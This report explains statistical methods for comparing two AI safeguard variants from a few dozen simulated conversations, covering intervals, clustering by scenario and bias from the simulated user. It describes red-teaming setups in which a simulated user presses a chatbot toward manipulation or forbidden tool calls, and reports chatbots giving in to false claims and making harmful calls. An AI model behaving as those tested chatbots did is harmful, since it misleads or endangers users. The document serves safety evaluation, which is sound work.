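# Comparing two AI safeguards from a small number of simulated conversations

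## What is compared, and what the numbers estimate

A safeguard is a technical measure that keeps an AI model from giving harmful answers. It may be a passage in the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message), a filter that blocks certain replies, or a change in training. When developers revise a safeguard, they need to know whether the new version fails less often than the old one. Testing it on real users is slow and may harm some of them, so developers often simulate the conversations instead. One language model plays the user, the chatbot under test replies, and after several exchanges another model reads the transcript and judges whether the safeguard failed. The developers test both versions this way and compare the number of failures. They often run only a few dozen conversations per version, so few that the choice of statistical method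 can change the conclusion.

### One simulated conversation

Each test begins from a scenario, which consists of an opening prompt, a persona and a goal for the simulated user. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios for chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Each scenario pairs a persona, including its mood and circumstances, with a companion character that suits it. Two more sentences describe a recent event that leads the persona to contact the companion, and a conversational move that probes for one harmful behaviour, such as manipulation. The model that plays the persona is instructed to press for that behaviour. The chatbot is not told about the test and receives only its character description, the dialogue so far and a fixed cue to respond. After one, three, five or seven turns, a third model, the judge, labels the dialogue unsafe if the chatbot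 materially showed the behaviour, and safe if it declined, redirected or otherwise avoided it.

The share of unsafe dialogues depends on the number of turns. Averaged over ten chatbots, it rose from 9.8% at one turn to 28.1% at seven. The chatbot's first reply was unsafe in only about 16% of the unsafe seven-turn dialogues, so a single-question test would have missed most of them.

Some judges give ratings rather than a yes or no. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Its judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, and rates the conversation on five dimensions, with ratings from best practice down to high potential for harm. To calculate a failure rate from such ratings, evaluators have to decide which ones count as failures, and they should do so before seeing any results. They also need a rule for unfinished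 conversations. Liao and colleagues left out dialogues that the simulator's own safety filter had cut short. This is reasonable, but it can bias the comparison if one version of a safeguard leads to more of these cut-offs than the other.

The experiment compares two safeguard variants, A and B, for example the same model with two different system prompts, or with and without a filter. The simulated user, the judge and the number of turns stay the same for both. A conversation is one complete dialogue with one variant, and the judge scores it once.

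### Why there are so few of them

Long dialogues require more model calls than single questions. In *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn agents, the average conversation had 9.1 turns and took about 9 calls to the tested model plus 17 to the model behind the simulated user. Running 40 scenarios with two variants would therefore take roughly 2,100 calls, not counting the judge's. Some designs use longer conversations, with 20 turns in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) and up to 30 in the settings that Belli and colleagues recommend.

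Still, computing is probably not the tightest limit for most teams. Liao and colleagues could attempt 52,000 dialogues, 1,300 at each of four lengths with each of ten chatbots, because a language model wrote the personas and scenarios. The numbers are smaller when experts help with the writing. For the suicide-risk evaluation of Belli and colleagues, clinicians set the mix of risk levels, language models drafted biographies and opening phrases, and clinicians then checked the whole list. This process produced 100 personas, ten times as many as the first version had.

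Human review of the transcripts is the other bottleneck. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), a safety evaluation of mental-health dialogue, required about 125,000 model calls and 218 hours of human review, and the review was the main burden. In *Beyond Prompt* (2026), a study of simulated patients with cognitive impairment, five graduate students rated a sample of 800 dialogues in an experiment that took seven working days. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), twelve people rated only 37 conversations.

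According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), even the usual single-prompt safety data sets, with 100 to 500 harmful prompts each, are too small to compare systems reliably.

### An invented data set

Later calculations use the numbers from this invented example. A developer runs each of 40 scenarios once with variant A and once with variant B, which makes 80 conversations.

| Invented data | B fails | B holds | Total |
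|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| A holds | 1 | 27 | 28 |
| Total | 5 | 35 | 40 |

A fails in 12 of 40 conversations (30%) and B in 5 of 40 (12.5%), a difference of 17.5 percentage points. The whole difference comes from the nine discordant scenarios, in which only one variant fails. A alone fails in eight of them and B alone in one, a net difference of 7 out of 40, or 17.5 percentage points.

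### From counts to a failure rate

The 30% is the observed share of failures. The developer wants to know A's failure rate, the probability that a conversation with A ends in a failure. If the developer ran everything again, the simulated user would phrase things differently, the chatbot would reply differently, and the number of failures might be 9 or 15.

The binomial distribution describes how much such a count varies. If *n* conversations are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the probability of exactly *k* failures is

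C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* conversations fail. Take ten conversations and a failure rate of 20%. The most likely count is two failures, and even that has a probability of only 30%. No failures at all has a probability of 11%, so one run in nine would make this safeguard look perfect.

The standard error summarizes the same variation as the standard deviation of the estimated rate over repeated experiments. For a binomial count it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Substituting the observed rates for the unknown *p* gives 7.2 percentage points for A and 5.2 for B in the invented data. Because *n* is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many conversations.

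A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, the method that Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends. This gives 15.8% to 44.2% for A and 2.3% to 22.7% for B. The intervals overlap, but that does not show that A and B are equally good. Comparing them requires an interval for the difference between A and B.

The "95%" means that over many repetitions of the experiment, 95% of the intervals the method produces should contain the true rate. The share that actually do is the method's coverage, which can be far below 95% in small samples. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% and the developer runs 20 conversations. There is a 36% chance of seeing no failures. The estimated rate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0% and misses the true rate. Across all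 possible failure counts, the method's coverage is about 64%. This problem is common in tests of safeguards, where few failures are expected.

The recipe relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution. Anthropic intended it for evaluations with hundreds or thousands of questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the recipe when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and recommends Bayesian intervals or frequentist ones better suited to small samples. Forty scenarios are well below that threshold, so the intervals just given for A and B are only illustrative.

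A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a given hypothesis is true. Suppose a developer states that a safeguard fails in 20% of conversations, and a tester who suspects a higher rate sees five failures in ten. If the stated rate is correct, the probability of five or more failures is 3.3%, so the p-value is 0.033. This is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the tester would reject the developer's figure. The p-value is not the probability that the figure is right, because the calculation assumes that it is. In a comparison of two variants, the hypothesis is normally that both have the same failure rate.

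Power is the probability that the planned test detects a difference of a stated size. The tester with ten conversations rejects the developer's figure of 20% after five or more failures (four would give a p-value of 0.12). That happens 62% of the time if the true failure rate is 50%, but only 15% of the time if it is 30%, so the test would usually miss a safeguard that fails one and a half times as often as its developer states. A "not significant" result from such a test is very weak evidence that the developer's figure is right.

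### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

Two failure rates can be compared in at least three ways. In the invented data, the absolute difference is 17.5 points, and the ratio of the rates is 30/12.5 = 2.4. The odds of failure are failures divided by non-failures, 12/28 for A and 5/35 for B, so the odds ratio is 3.0. The odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of rates when failures are rare, but failures here are common enough that reading "odds ratio 3" as "three times as often" overstates the gap.

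The choice can decide which of two effects looks larger. Liao and colleagues give failure rates for one-turn and seven-turn dialogues, and the last three columns here follow from them by arithmetic:

| Chatbot | One turn | Seven turns | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.24% | 5.39% | 4.2 points | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.02% | 57.91% | 34.9 points | 2.5 | 4.6 |

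Longer conversations do far more damage to Qwen3-32B than to GPT-5.6 Luna when measured by the difference, but more to GPT-5.6 Luna when measured by the ratio. The odds ratio is about the same for both chatbots.

For choosing between two safeguards, the absolute difference is the most useful of the three measures because it can be read as a number of failures. A difference of 17.5 points means 175 fewer failures in every 1,000 conversations of the tested kind, which a developer can weigh against variant B's price and any needless refusals it causes. A ratio of 2 could mean a drop from 60% to 30% or from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. With few conversations, the better variant may also well have no failures, in which case the ratio is undefined because it requires dividing by zero, but the difference can still be calculated.

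However, the absolute difference depends on how much pressure the scenarios apply, which is a weakness. Liao and colleagues tried different models as the simulated user and chose the one that drew out the most failures. Ordinary users will mostly press less hard, so both failure rates will be lower and the difference between them will probably shrink. The ratio may carry over better to ordinary use, but this isn't guaranteed. It is sensible to report both failure rates alongside the difference so that readers can calculate the other measures.

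### What official guidance covers

Official guidance on AI evaluation mostly concerns capability, meaning what a model can do, rather than safeguards. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft called AI 800-2 for public comment. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is for technical staff who evaluate language models with automated benchmarks, and it covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's introduction as saying that "many practices also apply to evaluating other behavioral properties", with robustness as the example. According to the same comment, the draft separates two sources of variation that matter just as much for safeguards: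 a model's answers differ from run to run, and its score depends on which test items were sampled.

The second document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It is available on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute. The document does not cover safeguard testing (even when automated), propensity evaluations (which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), or the interpretation of results. A comparison of two safeguards by their failure rates falls under all three exclusions. The document's general advice still applies, which is to report the uncertainty, run several trials per item, use power analysis to choose the number of items, and check an automated judge against human judgements on a representative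 sample. However, it names no method for small counts and gives no procedure for comparing two variants on the same scenarios.

### What the analyst has to settle

Whoever runs or reviews the comparison must then make several decisions in order, because each one limits the next. The first is the unit of evidence, which could be each of the 80 conversations in the invented data or each of the 40 scenarios. This includes deciding whether the scenarios represent only themselves or a wider population, a distinction that NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* draws for benchmark questions. The next decision is whether to treat the results as paired. A and B faced the same scenarios here, so the analysis should use all four cells of the table and not only the totals of 12 and 5. If each variant had faced different scenarios, only the totals would be available.

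The next decision is how to handle repeated conversations from the same scenario. These tend to end alike, so ten of them usually carry less information about a safeguard than ten conversations from ten scenarios. Calculating a sample size requires fixing the unit, the pairing and the repeats first, because the standard error depends on all three. Correcting for the judge's mistakes comes last, because the correction applies to the counts that the earlier decisions define. In the invented data, if the judge had wrongly passed three of B's 35 apparent successes, B's failure rate would be 20% instead of 12.5%.

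## When simulated conversations can be treated as independent

The binomial formula assumes that conversations are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not help predict the outcome of another. Whether this holds depends on what the analyst already knows. Suppose variant A fails in 30% of conversations overall, but one scenario has produced four failures in four conversations. An analyst who knows only the overall rate should now expect a fifth conversation from that scenario to fail too, because the scenario is probably hard. If the analyst already knew that A fails in 90% of conversations from this scenario, the estimated chance that the fifth fails would still be 90% after the four failures.

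### Fixed and sampled scenarios

An analyst may treat the 40 scenarios in the test as a fixed scenario set and ask how often A fails on them. Repeating the experiment then means running the same 40 scenarios again, with fresh replies from the simulated user and the chatbot. Each scenario keeps its own failure rate, so the new conversations are independent given the scenario, even if several start from the same one.

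The analyst may instead want to know how often A fails on scenarios of this kind, including those nobody has written yet. This treats the scenarios as sampled, so repeating the experiment means drawing 40 new ones. If the draw includes a hard scenario, most conversations that start from it will fail, so their outcomes are correlated.

NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, is the official statement of this distinction. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to them. NIST's web page summarizing the document, *New Report*, leaves the choice between them to the evaluator but recommends stating it explicitly. It adds that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the choice can determine whether a comparison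 finds a significant difference.

The scenarios are best treated as a fixed set when they matter in themselves, such as when a developer wants to know whether a new safeguard handles 40 specific past incidents. Most comparisons of safeguards are meant to apply beyond the scenarios tested, because no real user will behave exactly like a simulated persona. For these comparisons, treating the scenarios as a sample is the better default.

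The wider population is often hard to describe, though, because hardly anyone draws test scenarios at random from real conversations. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) generated two candidates for each of the 500 scenarios in *FIGS*, a test of whether chatbots give in to users who press a false claim. If a particular chatbot failed on only one candidate, they kept that one, and otherwise they chose at random. The scenarios therefore represent what this selection produces, and they are harder than ordinary conversation. An interval for sampled scenarios accounts for the other scenarios the same process could have produced, but not for the difference between those scenarios and real use.

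### Intraclass correlation and design effect

How much the two views differ depends on how unequal the scenarios are. Let *p_i* be the failure rate of scenario *i*, and *p* the mean of these rates. The intraclass correlation is

ρ = Var(*p_i*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

The numerator is the variance of failure rates across scenarios. The denominator is the variance of a single outcome, coded 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, from a randomly chosen scenario. ρ is 0 if all scenarios have the same failure rate, and 1 if every scenario either always fails or never fails.

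This ratio is the correlation between two outcomes from the same scenario. Two conversations from scenario *i* both fail with probability *p_i*², which averages *p*² + Var(*p_i*) over scenarios. Two conversations from different scenarios both fail with probability *p*². The difference, Var(*p_i*), is the covariance of two outcomes from the same scenario, and dividing it by the variance of one outcome gives ρ.

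Now let *k* be the number of conversations per scenario. The variance of the number of failures in one scenario is the sum of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of conversations:

*kp*(1 − *p*) + *k*(*k* − 1)ρ*p*(1 − *p*) = *kp*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ].

Independent conversations would give only *kp*(1 − *p*). The factor in square brackets is the design effect, by which clustering multiplies the variance. With *m* scenarios drawn independently of each other, the standard error of the overall failure rate is

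√(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*mk*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]).

For a fixed scenario set, differences between scenarios are no source of error, because every repetition uses the same scenarios. Of the variance *p*(1 − *p*), the share ρ lies between scenarios and the share 1 − ρ within them. Only the second share remains, and the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ)/(*mk*)).

As an example, take 40 scenarios with 5 conversations each, a failure rate of 30% and an intraclass correlation of 0.5.

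| Calculation | Variance multiplied by | Standard error | 95% interval around 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scenario set | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 2.3 points | 25.5% to 34.5% |
| Plain binomial formula | 1 | 3.2 points | 23.6% to 36.4% |
| Sampled scenarios | 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 | 5.6 points | 19.0% to 41.0% |

The plain binomial formula is wrong for both questions because it treats each of the 200 conversations as coming from a newly drawn scenario. When the set of 40 scenarios is fixed, each contributes exactly five conversations every time, so the formula includes variation from drawing scenarios that cannot occur, and the interval is too wide. When the scenarios are sampled, the interval is too narrow because there were only 40 draws, not 200.

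The effective sample size is the number of conversations divided by the design effect, here 200/3, or about 67. Repeating the same scenarios more times would not raise it much, because it cannot exceed *m*/ρ, which is 80 in this example. This limit matters when a developer divides a budget between scenarios and repeats.

An intraclass correlation of 0.5 is visible in the raw counts. If the scenarios' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for varying probabilities, the safeguard will hold in all five conversations in about 19 of the 40 scenarios, fail in all five in about 4, and have mixed results in about 17. If every scenario had the same 30% failure rate, the safeguard would hold all five times in only about 7 scenarios and fail all five times in almost none.

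The intraclass correlation, ρ, can't be inferred from the average failure rate. NIST describes a group of language models that averaged about 83% on each of two sets of test questions. One set contained word problems about simple tables, and the other asked whether logical arguments were valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, and their results differed more from one table question to the next. The table questions therefore had the higher ρ, and repeating them would have added less information.

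With one conversation per scenario, the design effect is 1 and the plain formula is correct for sampled scenarios. NIST likewise found that a simple average, with a standard error based on the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. In the invented data, each variant had one conversation in each of 40 scenarios, so the standard errors of 7.2 points for A and 5.2 for B are appropriate for sampled scenarios. They are too large for a fixed set, but we cannot tell by how much from these data, because estimating ρ requires repeated conversations in the same scenario.

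### Shared prompts, personas and translations

Clustering by scenario is not always enough, because different scenarios can also produce similar outcomes. This is likely when two scenarios use the same persona, or when one is a paraphrase or translation of the other. If 40 scenarios are each written in five languages, counting them as 200 independent scenarios would exaggerate the evidence. To account for this, the analyst can record what each conversation shares with others and cluster the results by the largest group that shares something important. When groupings cross, for example when every persona appears with every opening prompt, no single grouping captures all the dependence, and the analyst needs a statistical model with a term for each grouping.

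Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) handled this problem carefully in *PRISM*. They tested whether altering language models' internal activations changed how often the models proposed harmful tool calls, which are commands to outside software such as a personnel database. The final test had 40 scenarios, each in five languages and with four random seeds, which made 800 responses per condition. Because some scenarios were closely related, the researchers sorted the 40 into 19 families. They then used a method called a cluster bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval. They drew 19 families at random with replacement, kept all translations, seeds and conditions of a family together, and recalculated the effect. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the interval from the spread of the results.

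In Llama-3.1-70B, the intervention reduced the rate of harmful calls from 48.4% to 13.0%. The bootstrap interval for the reduction runs from 23.2 to 46.5 percentage points. The usual formula, which assumes that the 800 responses per condition are independent, would give an interval about a third as wide, roughly 31 to 39 points. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a similar intervention reduced the rate from 69.5% to 42.8%. The bootstrap interval for that reduction, 20.4 to 31.6 points, is only about a fifth wider than the usual formula would give.

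Both models faced the same 19 families, so the structure of the test cannot explain this contrast. The likely reason is that each model faced the same scenarios with and without the intervention. A family that produces many harmful calls in both conditions adds nothing to the uncertainty about the difference. Uncertainty comes from families in which the intervention works unusually well or badly, and its effect probably varied more between families in the larger model. Similarly, the interval for the difference between two safeguards widens when the benefit varies more from scenario to scenario. A high intraclass correlation within each variant does not by itself mean that this variation is large.

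Even these intervals may be somewhat too narrow. Nineteen is a small number of clusters for a bootstrap, and Bonás and colleagues caution that requests in different families can still share a theme.

Conversations can also be clustered by chatbot. Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, analysed 1,272 conversations with 14 language models. Responses were unsafe in 14.4% of conversations where the user's questions contradicted medical evidence, for instance by promoting an unproven therapy, and in 5.1% of those where the questions agreed with the evidence. The odds ratio was 3.14 (95% interval 2.07 to 4.78). When the researchers allowed for correlation between conversations with the same model, and also adjusted for conversation format, the odds ratio hardly changed but the interval widened to 1.32 to 7.01.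 On the logarithmic scale used for such intervals, that is twice as wide, about what a quarter as many independent conversations would give. The correction doesn't account for similarity between conversations about the same treatment, although the same 30 treatments came up with every model.

A developer who tests two safeguards on a single chatbot has no clusters of this kind. They appear when the developer tests them on several chatbots and wants to conclude that one safeguard is better for chatbots in general.

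### Turns and shared openings

The turns of a conversation depend strongly on one another because each reply responds to everything before it. A chatbot that has accepted a false claim in its third reply will often build on it in the fourth. The simplest remedy is to score each conversation once. Kouzy and colleagues did this, which gave them 1,272 scores from 6,360 replies. Counting every reply separately would have made the sample look five times as large. Evaluators who need a score for every turn can collect them if they treat each conversation as one cluster.

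Conversations can also share their opening turns. To save computing, a tester may generate several new continuations from an interesting point in a finished dialogue. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) uses this technique to look for failures. Its method found more errors for the same amount of generated text, but branching alone found failures in fewer tasks than complete new conversations did. The branches share everything the chatbot said before the split, so if it had already begun to give in, most of them may fail.

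Branching also tends to bias estimates of a failure rate upward. Branches start at points chosen because they look critical, so failures tend to be more common among branches than among complete conversations. Adjusting the standard error does not correct this bias. Branches are useful for finding weaknesses, but a comparison of two failure rates should use conversations that each start from the beginning. If a data set already contains branches, the analyst can exclude them and use only the original dialogues.

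### Temperature, caches, memory and service changes

A language model usually picks each word at random according to calculated probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely words. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely word. If the simulated user and the chatbot both run at temperature zero, repeating a scenario produces the same dialogue, although tiny numerical differences can still change a word. Every scenario then has a failure rate close to 0 or 1. The intraclass correlation is therefore close to 1 and the design effect is close to *k*, so five conversations per scenario provide about as much information as one.

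The remedy is to run the chatbot at the temperature real users will get and to let the simulated user vary its wording. Raising the chatbot's temperature just to make the repeats differ would be a mistake, because it would change the behaviour under test.

Cached replies cause a different problem. A response cache stores an answer and returns it whenever the same request comes in again, so a reply that looks new may be a copy. Identical dialogues at temperature zero reflect how the system behaves under those settings, but with a cache, the chatbot could have answered differently if it had generated a new reply. The copies are therefore not independent even for a fixed scenario set, and the formula with 1 − ρ would understate the error. The developer should turn off response caching for the test. The prompt caching that many providers offer stores only the processed input and does not cause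 this problem.

An automated tester can adapt within a conversation without making the conversations depend on each other. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the simulated user has instructions to persist and to change tactics when the chatbot deflects, but it starts each conversation with an empty history. Later conversations do depend on earlier ones if the tester carries lessons between them, for example by keeping a list of arguments that worked. The failure rate then tends to rise during the run. If the tester attacks safeguard A first and B second, B faces a more experienced tester and may look worse than A even if it is the better safeguard.

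Clearing the tester's memory after every conversation solves this. If the tester is meant to learn across conversations, as in a simulation of a determined attacker, all the conversations between two memory resets count as one observation. The developer needs several such series for each variant, all starting from the same state.

The service behind a chatbot can also change during a test, because the provider updates the model, modifies a filter or has an outage. Conversations before the change then have something in common that later ones lack. This is more likely in long studies, such as that of Kouzy and colleagues, who collected their conversations between March and September 2025. The worst arrangement is to run all the conversations with A before those with B, since any change in between then looks like a difference between the safeguards. Running A and B alternately or in random order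 spreads the effect of a change over both. It also helps to request a specific dated version of each model where the provider offers one, as Bonás and colleagues did for their judges, and to record the time of every conversation so that the first half of the run can be compared with the second.

### One simulated user behind every conversation

Most tests use one language model as the simulated user throughout. *ImpactBench* selected Claude Sonnet 5 for every conversation after five experts rated the realism of six candidate models on ten scenarios without knowing which model was which. Using the same simulator for both safeguards makes the comparison fairer, but all results depend on how that one model behaves. For instance, it may give up too early or press in a way that one of the safeguards happens to detect.

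Running more conversations does not average this out. Suppose a developer could reasonably have chosen among many simulator models, and the measured failure rate would vary between them with a standard deviation of τ. With a single simulator, the variance of the estimate is τ² plus the variance due to scenarios and random replies. Only the second part shrinks as the test grows. If τ is 4 points, the standard error in the example with 40 sampled scenarios rises from 5.6 to √(5.6² + 4²) = 6.9 points, and no number of scenarios or repeats can bring it below 4. The developer also cannot estimate τ from this test, because all the conversations use the same simulator and so form a single cluster, which gives no information about variation between clusters.

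Several recent studies have measured how much an agent's score depends on the model that simulates the user. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, kept GPT-5.5 as the customer-service agent in 375 tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. Across seven simulators, the agent's mean score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796, where 1 means that it completed every task. In the retail tasks alone, its success rate ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. The study ran each task only once with each simulator, so some of this variation is noise, but with 114 retail tasks the standard error of each success rate is below 5 percentage points.

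The same study suggests how simulators cause such differences. Their most common error, volunteering information before the agent asked for it, barely affected the agent's success. Simulated customers strayed from their goal much less often, for example by stopping too early, but this lowered the agent's success rate by about 52 points on average. In a safeguard test, the equivalent would be a simulated user who drops a harmful request after the first refusal, which would make both variants look safer than they are.

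*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller spread. With GPT-4o as the agent in 115 retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The difference is about three standard errors, but the researchers ran each simulator only three times, and this is the largest difference among six possible comparisons.

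In *TurnFlow*, changing the simulator moved each tested model's success rate on 100 scenarios by at most four points, about as much as chance could produce. This may be partly because fixed rules determined what the simulated user would do next, while the simulator's language model only interpreted the agent's replies and wrote the user's messages. Developers who want results that depend less on the simulator could copy this design, but their simulated user would be less flexible.

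None of these studies measured the failure rate of a safeguard, so the size of the effect there remains uncertain.

For a comparison, it matters more whether the simulator affects both variants equally. If it adds five points to both failure rates, the difference between them stays the same. The evidence that these effects cancel is mixed. In *TurnFlow*, the gap between the best and second-best models was 5, 7 or 10 points depending on the simulator, though no model's rate moved by more than four points. With 100 scenarios, this may also be chance. The contrast is larger in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), which tested four assistants that offer help without being asked, on 50 scenarios with four runs of each. Success rates ranged from 13% to 26% with Claude as the simulated user and from 11% to 44% with Qwen, so the gap between the best and worst assistants grew from 13 to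 33 points.

Neither *TurnFlow* nor *Proactive Agent Research Environment* found that simulators favour models from their own developer. If a simulator did favour one system, though, developers might not notice. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with simulated users designed to give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but three existing suites for checking simulator quality all failed to detect the bias.

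The practical remedy is to repeat at least part of the comparison with a simulator from another model family. Seshadri and colleagues also recommend reporting results for several user models. If B fails less often than A with each simulator, the choice of simulator is unlikely to explain B's advantage. Two or three simulators are too few to estimate τ, so it is better to report their results separately than to merge them into one interval.

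Switching simulators does not remove errors they all share. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, too similar in style and too quick to provide complete information, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. An average over all 31 would have the same bias.

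The error can also go in either direction. Seshadri and colleagues found that on tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants from the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Part of this contrast is probably a statistical artefact, because the researchers grouped the tasks using only five simulated runs each, and an agent that fails a task five times may still have a true success rate well above zero. Measuring an error common to all simulators requires conversations with real people.

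### Checks on the data

The easiest check is to count duplicate transcripts. Two long dialogues generated at ordinary temperatures should almost never match word for word, so an exact match suggests a cache, a temperature of zero or a record saved twice. Dialogues that are identical for the first few turns and then diverge suggest a shared opening.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six language models for harmful tool calls. Of its 18,144 rows of data, 648 were found to be duplicates created by overlapping batches of the experiment. The duplicates made up less than 4% of the total, but all of them belonged to two models under the same system prompt. If they had not been removed, the samples for those two models under that prompt would have been a third too large.

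Another check is to estimate ρ from a pilot in which each scenario has at least two conversations with the same variant. With exactly two, the probability that their outcomes differ is 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ), where *p* is the failure rate. If *p* is 30%, the outcomes would differ in 42% of scenarios if the conversations were independent. If they differ in only 21%, the estimate of ρ is 1 − 21/42 = 0.5.

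With more repeats, the usual method is a one-way analysis of variance. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applies it to repeated runs of AI agents, using only groups with at least three completed runs. For *k* conversations per scenario, it gives

ρ = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (*k* − 1) × MSW),

where MSB is the mean square between scenarios and MSW the mean square within them. The groups in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* were configurations of an agent on a given task. Pooling the scores of several tasks would have inflated the estimate, because differences between tasks would have counted as differences between configurations. An analyst of safeguards would make a similar mistake by treating every combination of scenario and variant as a group and pooling A and B. It is safer to estimate ρ for each variant separately.

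Estimates of ρ from small pilots are very rough. If two conversations differ in 21% of 40 scenarios, the 95% interval for that share is about 8% to 34%, which corresponds to a ρ between 0.2 and 0.8. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found that estimates of the intraclass correlation stabilized after 8 to 16 trials per question for structured tasks, and after 32 or more for complex reasoning. Few pilots have that many, so it is sensible to calculate the standard error with a high value of ρ as well as with the estimated one. Assuming ρ = 1 is the most cautious choice as long as the scenarios are independent, and it makes the effective sample size equal to the number of scenarios.

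The last check compares the pooled result with the result from one randomly chosen conversation per scenario. *Mind the GAP* includes a check of this type. Cartagena and Teixeira used 42 scenarios designed to get the model to perform a forbidden action, with two wordings of each scenario and three runs of each wording. They compared three system prompts, one of which added an instruction to verify that an action was authorized before calling any tool. With this instruction, the share of runs without a forbidden tool call rose from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

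The researchers tested 18 such differences, three per model, with a *z*-test, which divides the difference between two rates by its standard error. They pooled about 252 runs per model and prompt as if the runs were independent, but acknowledge that repeated runs are correlated and that this makes the standard errors too small. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that 16 of the 18 differences were significant. They then repeated the analysis on 100 random selections of the runs, each with only one run per wording, or about 84 runs per model and prompt. Thirteen of the 16 differences remained significant, including the improvement from the safety instruction in all six models.

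This makes the main finding much more credible. The three differences that lost significance do not show that the pooled tests were wrong about them. They were the smallest of the 16, and removing two thirds of the data increases the standard error by a factor of √3 even if all runs are independent. The check is also incomplete because the 84 runs still include two wordings of each scenario, and a stricter version would keep only one run per scenario, leaving 42. However, the *z*-test doesn't account for the fact that all three system prompts were tested on the same scenarios. This usually makes the standard error of a difference too large, which is the opposite of the error caused by treating related runs as independent.

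The confidence intervals for the individual rates have no such compensation. The 31% rate for GPT-5.2 has a published interval of 27% to 34%. This rate also pools three ways of monitoring the model, so it is based on about 756 runs, or 18 per scenario. If the intraclass correlation were 0.5, the design effect would be 9.5 and the effective sample size about 80. The interval would then extend from roughly 21% to 41% if the scenarios are treated as a sample from a larger set. The published interval comes from an exact method, which is exact only for independent runs and does not correct for runs that share a scenario.

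## Intervals and tests when each variant has its own scenarios

The simplest comparison uses each scenario once. A developer writes 80 scenarios, randomly assigns 40 to variant A and the rest to B, and runs one conversation from each. Because the assignment is random, only chance can give one variant harder scenarios, and if the scenarios are independent, so are the 80 conversations. The same formulas apply when an analyst has only the totals for each variant, for example from two separate reports. Without random assignment, however, a difference in results may come from the scenarios rather than the variants.

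The calculations below treat the invented data, 12 failures in 40 for A and 5 in 40 for B, as if each variant had faced its own 40 scenarios. An analysis that uses the pairing can reach a different conclusion, even with the same counts.

### An exact interval for one failure rate

If A's true failure rate were 10%, 12 or more failures in 40 would occur less than once in 2,000 experiments, so A's 12 failures are not compatible with that rate. They are compatible with a rate of 20%, at which 12 or more failures would occur about 9% of the time. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval extends this reasoning to every possible rate and also checks whether the count is improbably low. It excludes a rate if the probability of 12 or more failures, or of 12 or fewer, would be below 2.5%.

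For *k* failures in *n* conversations, the lower limit *p_L* and the upper limit *p_U* therefore solve

P(*X* ≥ *k* | *p_L*) = 0.025 and P(*X* ≤ *k* | *p_U*) = 0.025,

where *X* is a binomial count. For A, the solutions are 16.6% and 46.5%. For B, they are 4.2% and 26.8%.

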